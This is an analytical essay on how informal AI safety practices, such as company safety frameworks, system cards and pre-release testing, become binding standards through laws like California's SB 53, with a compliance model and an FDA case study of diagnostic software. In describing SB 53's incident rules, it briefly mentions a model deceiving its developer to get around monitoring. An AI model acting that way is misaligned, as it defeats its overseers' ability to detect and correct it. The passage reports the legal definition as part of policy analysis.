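# How informal technical norms for AI become binding standards, and how they fail or are reversed

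## What it means for a technical norm to bind

A technical norm is a specific practice, test or number for building, testing or releasing an AI system. An example is "Before releasing a new model, test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon." Many norms for advanced AI began as habits or promises of the companies that build it. Before any law required it, these companies tested their models for dangerous abilities, published results and wrote down what they would do if a model proved too dangerous. A company can now be fined for neglecting some of these practices. Others are still promises, and companies have withdrawn some of them. Whether a norm binds a company depends mostly on who applies it and what happens to a company that ignores it.

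### Frontier models, tests and thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with the companies that build them. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, defines the term about as loosely. A loose definition is fine in a survey but would be a problem in a statute, because a company needs to know in advance whether a duty covers it.

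Legislators have therefore looked for something they can count, and they often choose a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes both the first training run and any later retraining, according to the text of the law reproduced by the online archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), by lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, summarises the law's duties as disclosure, reporting and transparency.

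A capability evaluation is more direct evidence that a model is dangerous than the size of its training run. Testers set the model tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, and record how well it does. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a promise that if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. Test results often don't show clearly whether a model has reached the threshold. In 2025 several developers reported early warning signs, or said they could not rule out that further testing would show a new model had reached it, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

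A deployment condition is something a developer must do or show before it releases or uses a model. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, which it can do even if the report contains bad news. Meta set itself a much stricter condition. Under the version of its policy that Bengio and colleagues examined, it would not release a model whose risk it rated "high". Such a policy is a safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches set levels. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

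### From shared habit to rule

A de facto norm is a technical norm that developers generally follow although no law requires it. For example, publishing pre-release test results in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model, was common practice before California made a version of it compulsory. A newer technical norm is giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to a company. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, promised this in September 2026, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A promise from one or two companies does not make it a de facto norm, because the rest of the industry would have to adopt it too.

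Developers can keep a habit going among themselves, but a habit is easier to enforce when a common body looks after it. A common body is one organisation, public or private, that applies the same norm to many developers. The main candidates are these:

- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Department of Commerce, evaluates frontier models for the federal government.
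- The UK AI Security Institute, also a government body, tests frontier models and studies safeguards.
- US state authorities enforce state laws; in California the Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and the Attorney General can sue.
- Industry groups include the Frontier Model Forum, through which developers share information about risks, and a self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

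A norm is applied uniformly when every developer faces the same test, the same pass mark and the same consequence. Having a common body does not guarantee this. California's duty to publish a safety framework is uniform across the large developers it covers, but the contents of the frameworks differ. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta's framework barred the release of a model rated "high", while the framework of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for safeguards and security controls. Two companies could in principle find the same ability in their models, follow their own policies exactly, and reach opposite decisions about release.

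Entrenchment is the state in which a norm persists because changing it or departing from it has become burdensome. SB 53 slightly entrenches large developers' frameworks. According to the text in AGORA, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. It can still weaken the framework, but only publicly. The legislature also seems to have worried about entrenching the wrong number, because the state's Department of Technology must advise by January 2027, and every year after, on whether to update definitions such as the 10^26 threshold.

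Codification means writing an existing practice into a statute, regulation or official code. California's legislators were unusually open about doing this. In their findings, they credited the major developers with already making published frameworks "an industry best practice", and in the operative sections they made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

### Force in practice and force in law

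A norm is binding in practice when people are reliably worse off departing from it than following it, whether or not the law requires them to follow it. It is binding in law when a court or regulator may impose a legal consequence for breaking it. A norm can have either kind of force without the other, though people often confuse the two.

Large AI developers probably have both legal and reputational reasons to publish a safety framework in California. A developer that fails to publish one faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and would have to explain publicly why it has no safety policy when its competitors do. Most of the companies concerned had already written a framework, so complying takes little extra work.

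The same penalty clause may also give a norm legal force without practical force. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, and the same cap of $1 million applies. Even for the smallest such company, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. If the framework required a company to hold back a finished model for three months, a company that considered only the fine would release it. Real companies also consider their reputations and staff, and a single release might involve several violations, so the norm may still hold, though not because of the fine.

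Government testing before release looks like the reverse case. The Indian Express, in *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*, called such evaluations largely voluntary. Yet ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that the US government has pushed developers to submit models a month before release, and that the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns. A developer that has watched this happen to a competitor may well prefer a month's delay to the risk of refusing. This is an inference, and ITPro does not link the ban to any refusal to submit a model, so it is plausible but unproven that developers are bound in practice.

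Some norms have neither kind of force. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, but Bengio and colleagues found that AI companies' frameworks typically do not. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define their thresholds but lets them choose the thresholds themselves. A company can comply without setting a numerical limit, and it seems to have little to lose commercially when its competitors have none either.

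The word "voluntary" is a poor guide to whether a norm binds. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. But the code is meant to help them comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory, so a company that declines to sign must still satisfy the Act some other way.

### Five steps, not always in order

The full route from habit to enforceable rule has five steps.

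1. Practices become similar. Developers copy one another or make the same promise, as 16 of them did at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when they undertook to publish safety frameworks.
2. One body applies the practice again and again. It runs the same test on each new model and treats like results alike, so that its past decisions become a guide to the next one.
3. Developers come to expect this. They plan release dates around the test and hire people to prepare for it.
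4. Law or contract takes the practice up. A legislature codifies it, or a large customer makes it a term of purchase.
5. Someone punishes breaches. A regulator seeks a fine, a court awards damages, or the customer cancels.

Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes making voluntary pre-release testing compulsory once it has proved effective. Customary international law forms through a related process, in which consistent practice by states, together with a belief that the law requires it, can bind them without a treaty.

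California went almost directly from the first step to the fourth. Companies had begun to publish frameworks, but outside checks on whether they kept to them were scarce, and Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that there were still no standardised external audits. The legislature justified acting partly by its finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The second step came after the fourth, when the new law made state offices responsible for receiving reports and suing over breaches. A norm can also reach the fifth step early. A government that already has broad powers, over exports for example, can penalise companies for practices it dislikes before anyone has written a rule against those practices.

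A norm can also stop binding at any step. A developer can rewrite its framework. A testing body can lose its budget or start granting exceptions, and developers who have seen one exception will plan for more. A higher law can override a statute. SB 53, for example, does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. Penalties may also go unenforced. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53, so if that office chose not to sue, developers would still have legal duties but would not face those penalties for violating them.

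### Questions to ask of an alleged norm

Four questions help to test a claim that some practice "is now the standard" in AI: who applies the norm, to whom, with what exceptions, and what happens after a breach? The answers can be more complicated than a summary of the rule suggests, as they are for California's rule on reporting accidents.

According to the text in AGORA, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This appears to be a uniform duty backed by a common body.

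Most of the exceptions are in the definition of an incident. If an outsider steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds), the theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, even if the thief is a foreign intelligence service. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The Office may also designate a federal reporting scheme that is at least substantially equivalent, and developers could then choose to comply with that scheme instead.

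A further gap is that the duty to report covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, with revenue above $500 million. If a smaller company trained a model past the 10^26 line and failed to report a reportable incident, the Act's civil penalty would not apply to it. Unless a court found another legal route, it is doubtful that the duty would legally bind such a company. There may not be many companies in that position, because a training run of that size is expensive, but a young, well-funded developer with little revenue could be one.

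## How company safety practices became similar

Between 2023 and 2025, twelve AI developers published safety frameworks with much the same outline. The outline's origin is fairly clear, but it is less clear why so many companies adopted it or whether their practices are as similar as their frameworks.

### From one policy to twelve

Companies made public promises about safety before they wrote frameworks. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do. The companies did not say what test result would make them delay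 a release.

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities, with originating the broader approach. ARC Evals, now called METR, still catalogues and compares companies' frameworks.

Anthropic built the first version of its policy, from 2023, around "AI safety levels". These were loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable commitment was to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. METR's *Published company policies*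 lists eight later versions of the policy, including a rewrite in 2026, so the first version is a poor guide to what Anthropic promises today.

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies have since replaced those first versions.

Later that May, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, promising to publish their own frameworks. Only three of the sixteen already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later. The signatories had agreed to publish by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and most of the frameworks appeared around then. By March, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve policies, nine of them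 new.

The total was still twelve in December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

Chinese developers took a partly separate route. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The companies promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a model framework for other developers to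 adopt. It has "yellow lines", at which a developer takes extra precautions, and "red lines", which can lead it to restrict further development or release. This closely resembles the Western pattern, but as of late 2025 neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had signed the Seoul Commitments or published a framework.

### Why companies followed

The easiest cause to document is that companies had templates to work from. A company that needs a safety framework can save a lot of work by starting from someone else's. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it hoped its policy would inspire other companies. METR has written example drafts and offers to help developers that are considering a framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published technical reports on how to implement frameworks.

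It is harder to show who copied whom. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic. Anthropic claims in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that its policy encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". The order of events fits this claim, though Google DeepMind took eight months, but Anthropic has an interest in making it. The three companies also faced the same problem at the same time and could all read METR's proposal, so some of the similarity might have appeared without Anthropic's influence.

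Public pledges probably explain the later frameworks better than imitation does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, so at most five had one when the year began. METR already had twelve policies to compare in March, so at least seven must have come out in the first three months of the year, close to the Paris deadline. Some of these companies may have been planning a framework anyway, but it would be quite a coincidence for so many to finish at once. The six missing frameworks show that the pledge wasn't enough for every company.

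Rankings by outside groups may add pressure, since most companies want to avoid a low rank. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which came last. The effect of such rankings on companies is mostly conjecture. The best evidence comes from a study of an older index of telecommunications and technology companies, which found that the scores gave social movements information they could use. That finding doesn't establish whether the companies changed their behavior.

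Some companies may also have wanted to shape the law. Anthropic said in 2023 that it hoped to inspire policymakers, and the British government was already advocating such policies. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues. A company that expects regulation has an obvious reason to establish its own practice first, because a law that codifies the practice will require it to change little. For companies other than Anthropic, this motive is a guess, although a reasonable one.

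Staff movement may also have made these practices similar, but this too is conjecture. People often move between these companies, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Someone who has written one framework could write another quickly, probably with the same structure. But companies have little reason to record that a new employee brought a policy from a previous job, so staff movement could be important and still leave little evidence.

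### What the twelve frameworks share

In December 2025, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. The last column of this table is based on METR's lists of the companies that had each element.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | none |
| Accountability mechanisms | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |
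| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Stated timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. Cohere has four. The companies agree most about elements that are easy to promise, such as updating the policy. They agree less about halting development, which could mean giving up a product they have spent heavily on. Even so, two thirds of the companies set conditions for halting, a surprisingly high share given that no law required them to.

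METR checked only whether each element was present, so a weak version counted the same as a strong one. For example, its definition of accountability includes "intentions" to set up oversight. Most of the companies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Cohere's framework concentrates on other risks, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. The companies also word their thresholds differently, even for the same risk.

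In a stricter assessment from December 2025, researchers judged the same twelve frameworks much less favourably. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible for them. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for a promise that the company "will" do something than for a statement that it "may".

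Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company committed to a process for discovering previously unknown kinds of risk. A hypothetical framework combining the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors more thoroughly.

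The researchers deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark, so 34% isn't a failing grade in the ordinary sense, and industries like aviation have had decades to develop their methods. The ranking also depends on the evidence used. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but other assessments that consider published research and system cards put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI, which produced an earlier version of the assessment, had also helped G42 write the framework that came third, which was a possible conflict of interest.

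The low scores are still informative, because when a company's policy mostly says what it "may" do at each step, outsiders can't predict how it will handle a dangerous model, and they can't easily show afterwards that it broke its promise.

### Whether companies kept their promises

The White House commitments are a better test of conduct because they are older. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They applied these to all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every case and agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgements. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

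The average score was 53%. OpenAI led with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

The averages for particular commitments were more uneven. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, but many got those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and none scored above 67%. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the average would be about 21% even if the other five companies had all scored 67%.

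A zero here means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected, and a company might sensibly keep its security private to avoid helping thieves. The companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight commitments. But Wang and colleagues were lenient in some ways, giving credit for constructive steps even where a company was also doing something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned its child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

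The commitments were often too vague to test. Companies promised to work on "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", for instance, without saying what would count. The scope also widened between signings. In July 2023 the commitments covered only models more powerful than any in the industry. By September they covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which could include a new flagship model from a company well behind the leaders.

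It is also doubtful how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average, while the September group scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments partly described what the leading companies were already doing. Without scores from before the pledge, it is impossible to tell how much of it they were already doing.

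### From model cards to system cards

Model cards have a longer history than frameworks, so they show better how a practice becomes routine. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as short documents that developers would publish with each model, explaining what it was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. People worried at the time, for example, that a face-analysis model might work well for white men and badly for black women.

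Developers adopted the format and later expanded what it covered. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a long "system card" that covered dangerous abilities and safeguards as well as bias. Companies that signed the White House commitments then promised to report on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. Wang and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, all sixteen companies were reporting capabilities, and all but Apple were describing inappropriate uses.

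Companies report capabilities partly because doing so advertises their models. They have less to gain from publishing a model's weaknesses, and even OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the point for reporting limitations.

In 2025 several developers released important models without a card or published one late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July without a card and didn't publish one until August. Cards can also go out of date. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) noted that Meta had failed to update the system cards for Llama 4 Maverick to reflect changes.

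The norm may have survived these lapses. OpenAI's excuse suggests that it accepted the norm, since a company that felt free to skip system cards would not need to explain why one model didn't require one. But the excuse also shows that a norm does little to constrain companies when each one decides which of its models are covered. Late cards also matter because customers who use a model on its first day must do so without the safety results. As far as is publicly known, none of these companies had to withdraw its model.

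### How far similar documents show a shared norm

By the end of 2025, leading developers outside China were expected to publish a framework. The frameworks are good evidence of that norm, but weaker evidence of a norm about when to halt development. Eight companies had conditions for halting, but the similar wording of those conditions can't show what any of the companies would do if a test went badly just before an expensive release.

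Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, examined five of the more established frameworks and found that they had broadly the same structure but used different terms and procedures. For example, Anthropic gives much of the responsibility to a single Responsible Scaling Officer, while OpenAI relies on a Safety Advisory Group. Some of this variety is harmless, since a company that makes little except AI models may need different management from one the size of Google. It matters more that companies often don't explain in their frameworks why they chose a particular threshold, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Without those explanations, an outsider can't tell whether two companies are applying the same standard.

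Companies that departed from the norm also seem to have faced few consequences. The six Seoul signatories without a framework in late 2025 had missed a public deadline by most of a year, and the Seoul Commitments carried no penalty for that. They may have lost some reputation, and Mistral's last place in the 2026 index was surely unwelcome, but that is a small loss for a company that still has its customers and its models on sale. Publishing a framework had become a de facto norm among the leading developers, but it was probably not yet binding in practice.

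## Why firms obey a threshold that a regulator applies every time

The companies that missed the Seoul deadline could keep selling their models, but a drug company that ignores what its regulator wants often can't sell the drug. That threat can make firms follow a norm that isn't in any law, as long as they expect the regulator to carry out the threat.

### A simple model

Suppose a regulator must approve a product before anyone can sell it. In practice the regulator wants products to pass a certain test, although no law mentions the test. A firm can follow this norm at a cost c, or it can depart from the norm and hope for the best. If the regulator refuses the departure, the firm loses D, which covers the sales it misses during the delay and the expense of redoing the work. If q is the chance that the regulator refuses, a firm that cares only about money follows the norm when

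c ≤ q × D.

This model is only illustrative, and the numbers below are invented. If c is $4 million and D is $5 million, following the norm pays only when q is at least 0.8.

The firm doesn't know q, the probability that the regulator will refuse a departure from the threshold, but it can estimate q from how the regulator treated earlier departures. One simple estimate is (refusals + 1) / (departures + 2), which adds one imaginary refusal and one imaginary acceptance to the record. These additions keep the firm from treating two or three cases as proof of what will happen next.

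| Regulator's record | Estimated q | q × D | Does the firm follow the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No departures yet | 0.50 | $2.5 million | No |
| 3 refusals out of 3 | 0.80 | $4.0 million | Yes, just |
| 3 refusals out of 4 | 0.67 | $3.3 million | No |
| 15 refusals out of 20 | 0.73 | $3.6 million | No |
| 23 refusals out of 28 | 0.80 | $4.0 million | Yes, just |

A regulator that has refused 15 times has five times as many refusals as one that has refused three times, but the firm ignores it because it has also said yes five times. It must refuse eight more times in a row before the firm complies.

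A norm can survive some exceptions if it is cheap to follow. If following the norm cost only $1 million, the firm would comply whenever q was above 0.2, so it would obey any of the regulators in the table. Exceptions do the most harm when a norm costs nearly as much to follow as to break. In frontier AI, a norm of publishing a safety framework could survive many exceptions because publishing is cheap, but a norm of holding back a finished model probably couldn't.

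The reasons for an exception matter too. Suppose all five departures the regulator accepted were for products that treat rare diseases. A firm with an ordinary product should then leave them out of its count, which gives 15 refusals out of 15 and an estimate of 0.94.

Once every firm complies, the record stops growing, so the model's estimate of the chance of refusal stays at 0.80 even if the three refusals are ten years old and the regulator has since lost half its staff. A norm could last for years on reputation alone and then collapse when one firm tried a departure and got away with it. The estimate may also be too low for a firm with a weaker case, because the firms that ask for exceptions are often the ones with the best case for getting one.

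### Why firms follow guidance that is not law

US federal agencies publish a great deal of "guidance", general statements about how they plan to use their discretion or interpret the law. Because guidance is not supposed to bind anyone, an agency can issue it quickly, without the public notice and comment that a regulation requires. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) investigates whether firms follow it anyway, and why.

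Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. About a quarter were career officials, nearly half worked in industry, and most of the rest came from non-profit groups and unions. He started with well-connected people, asked them who else had experience with guidance, and then asked the people they named the same question. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation and focused most on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

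Interviewing people who know a system is a good way to learn how it works, but these interviewees weren't a random sample, and their answers can't be used to estimate the percentage of firms that comply. Of the 100 interviewees who worked outside the agencies, 58 had once been agency officials.

The strongest pressure Parrillo found was the need for prior approval. Drug makers spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on the studies they submit to the FDA. According to one former official, when a company asks to run a study differently from the guidance, the FDA often replies that the company can, but that this will be "a review issue". This means the company will learn whether the FDA accepts the study only after paying for it. A former senior official said the rules for getting approval were to find out what the FDA wants and then "do it and don't argue".

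Approval schemes put different amounts of pressure on firms, and the differences fit the model fairly well. A carmaker can't ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a delay of a year or two is enough for a competitor to get ahead. A paper mill must renew its air permit every five years, but if it applies on time, the old permit stays in force until the new one arrives. The mill loses little by waiting, so it argues with the EPA more freely than a carmaker would. Pesticide makers follow guidance closely until the EPA registers their product. After that, the EPA can cancel the registration only through a long proceeding, and an official told Parrillo that makers could then decline the agency's requests. Registration changes only D, since the agency and the product remain the same.

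A continuing relationship with an agency can have a similar effect. Examiners visit many US banks about once a year. The rules are so complicated that every bank breaks a few. Banks want examiners to assume that these mistakes were honest, and following guidance helps to earn that trust. One examiner criticised a bank by citing a magazine article he had written himself. The bank's advisers thought this was improper, but the bank chose not to fight. One interviewee suggested, as a rough guide, that a bank wouldn't antagonise its regulator to protect a business line worth $10 million or $20 million, but might for one worth $100 million.

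Some of this fear may have little basis. Several people who dealt with the FDA thought that companies exaggerated the danger of offending it, and one said that the staff who review new products often don't know about a company's disputes with other parts of the agency. But a firm acts on how likely it thinks refusal is, so it will comply even if it overestimates q.

The model fits less well with Parrillo's findings on compliance staff, because in many firms nobody seems to do the calculation. The people who read guidance are often scientists, engineers or compliance officers who see their job as keeping the agency satisfied. A lawyer who had worked at the FDA said such staff regard guidance as "the law", even when the company's own lawyers tell them it isn't. The general counsel of one very large company could not remember anyone ever asking whether the company could ignore a piece of guidance.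 In firms like this, obedience is an organisational habit that may outlast the conditions that first made it worthwhile.

Fear of punishment also matters where firms can act without asking permission, although the calculation is longer. The agency first has to notice the departure and open a case. Let p be the chance of that, K the cost of going through a proceeding whatever its result, v the chance that the agency finds a violation, and S the penalty. Putting together the four factors that Parrillo lists, a firm would comply when

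c ≤ p × (K + v × S).

An executive at a drug manufacturer said the company multiplies the probability of enforcement by the damage enforcement would do to its business, then compares the result with the benefits of not complying and the strength of its legal position.

K can be much larger than S. When news breaks that a listed company is under investigation for accounting fraud, the company typically loses far more market value than it later pays in fines and damages, about seven times as much according to one study that Parrillo cites, because customers and investors stop trusting it. The effect seems to be missing for pollution, where most victims don't do business with the polluter.

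Some penalties are so severe that even a small chance of one can make firms comply. The Department of Health and Human Services can exclude a hospital from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and hospitals have closed soon after being excluded. A provider facing that threat can hardly risk contesting the agency's reading of the rules, even if it has a good argument.

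### Where firms ignore guidance

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has none of these advantages with most employers. It doesn't approve anything in advance, and it has so few inspectors that the average employer can expect a visit perhaps once in a century. Officials at one campaign group put the usual fine at $3,000 to $5,000. On those figures, the expected fine is at most about $50 a year. A former OSHA official said the average construction company or manufacturer followed the agency's guidance "not at all".

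Very large companies are more attentive to OSHA, partly because they have safety departments, but some know more about safety than OSHA does and aren't impressed by its advice. One lawyer for employers thought that most of the other companies made an honest effort to keep their workers safe without studying the details of OSHA's documents.

The same guidance can affect firms differently, and its text can't explain the difference. Under the Clean Water Act, a landowner may need a permit to build on land that counts as part of "the waters of the United States", and for years guidance defined much of what counted. For an owner who asks the government whether a property is covered, the guidance works almost like a regulation, because the owner has to deal with officials who apply it. If an owner builds without asking, the EPA has to find the site and prove its case individually, and a judge doesn't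 have to accept the guidance. An environmental lawyer told Parrillo that the lack of a proper regulation made a real difference only for owners who built without asking.

Guidance was a poor substitute for law when the Federal Trade Commission, which polices fraud against consumers, dealt with companies that did not need its approval. Its former head of consumer protection described bringing about 25 cases against companies that cheated people in debt. The commission had to prove separately in each case that the conduct was illegal, and many other companies carried on as before. It could win cases quickly enough to force the schemes to close only after it finished a binding regulation.

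Parrillo concludes that the pressure to follow guidance comes mostly from how Congress designed each regulatory scheme, and seldom from officials trying to get around the law. If so, officials who control an approval that firms badly need should expect those firms to treat even a tentative suggestion as an order. The FDA publishes some guidance as drafts for public comment, and according to a trade association official, companies seeking approval almost always follow even the drafts.

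### Why regulators avoid exceptions

Parrillo found that officials face strong pressures against granting exceptions to guidance, many of them from industry. When an agency lets one firm depart from guidance, competitors that paid to comply complain that they are at a disadvantage. Others ask for the same treatment, and each request takes time to consider. Journalists and members of Congress may suspect favouritism.

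Adam Kushner, who ran civil enforcement at the EPA, gave a more practical reason. The EPA can't find every violation itself, so it needs companies to come forward and settle. They do this more readily if they can predict the penalty and trust that a rival in the same position will pay about as much. An agency that makes erratic exceptions loses some of this cooperation and so detects fewer violations. In the longer inequality, exceptions therefore lower p as well as v.

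An agency that never makes exceptions will sometimes force a firm to do something pointless. US courts can also strike down guidance that an agency treats as binding, although they rarely do so because of the agency's practice alone. Parrillo favours what he calls "principled flexibility", in which the agency publishes a written explanation of each exception and gives the same exception in every similar case from then on. In the model, a firm that reads the explanation knows whether to include the exception in its count.

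This approach should keep one exception from inviting many more, but someone has to investigate each request and write the reasons, and often a senior official with little time has to approve them. An agency with many applications and few staff may find it easier to refuse everyone. So a regulator can apply a threshold uniformly because it has thought hard about fairness or because it lacks the staff to consider individual cases. A firm looking only at the record would see the same refusals either way.

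### A pass mark for eye-disease software

The FDA has already had to decide how well an AI system must perform before it can replace an expert's judgement. IDx, an Iowa company, developed software called IDx-DR to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness if it isn't treated in time. A member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it finds signs of more than mild disease, without a specialist looking at the pictures. The FDA had never authorised an autonomous diagnostic system of this kind, so IDx could not use earlier decisions to predict what the agency would accept.

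The company could ask the FDA, however. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that they discussed the trial's goals with the FDA beforehand. The software was to detect at least 85% of the patients who had the disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of those who didn't (its specificity). The FDA's decision summary, reproduced on a website of device records in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, attributes these figures to the expected number of participants and to "prespecified regulatory requirements". The goals therefore depended partly on the size of the trial, as well as on a judgement about safety.

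IDx enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received a single four-hour training session. Professional photographers then took more detailed pictures of the same patients' eyes with different equipment. Three expert readers graded these pictures on an established severity scale without knowing the software's results, and the majority decided. For part of the trial, IDx recruited patients with high blood sugar so that enough of them would have serious disease.

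Of the 819 patients with usable results from both methods, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). After adjusting for the extra patients with high blood sugar, Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The FDA authorised the product on 11 April 2018, three months after IDx applied.

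The software met the specificity goal comfortably but the sensitivity goal only narrowly. Five fewer correct detections would have put unadjusted sensitivity below 85%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial didn't rule out a true sensitivity below the goal. The software also gave no answer for 33 patients because of poor images, and 10 of them had the disease. If those 10 had counted as misses, sensitivity would have been about 83%.

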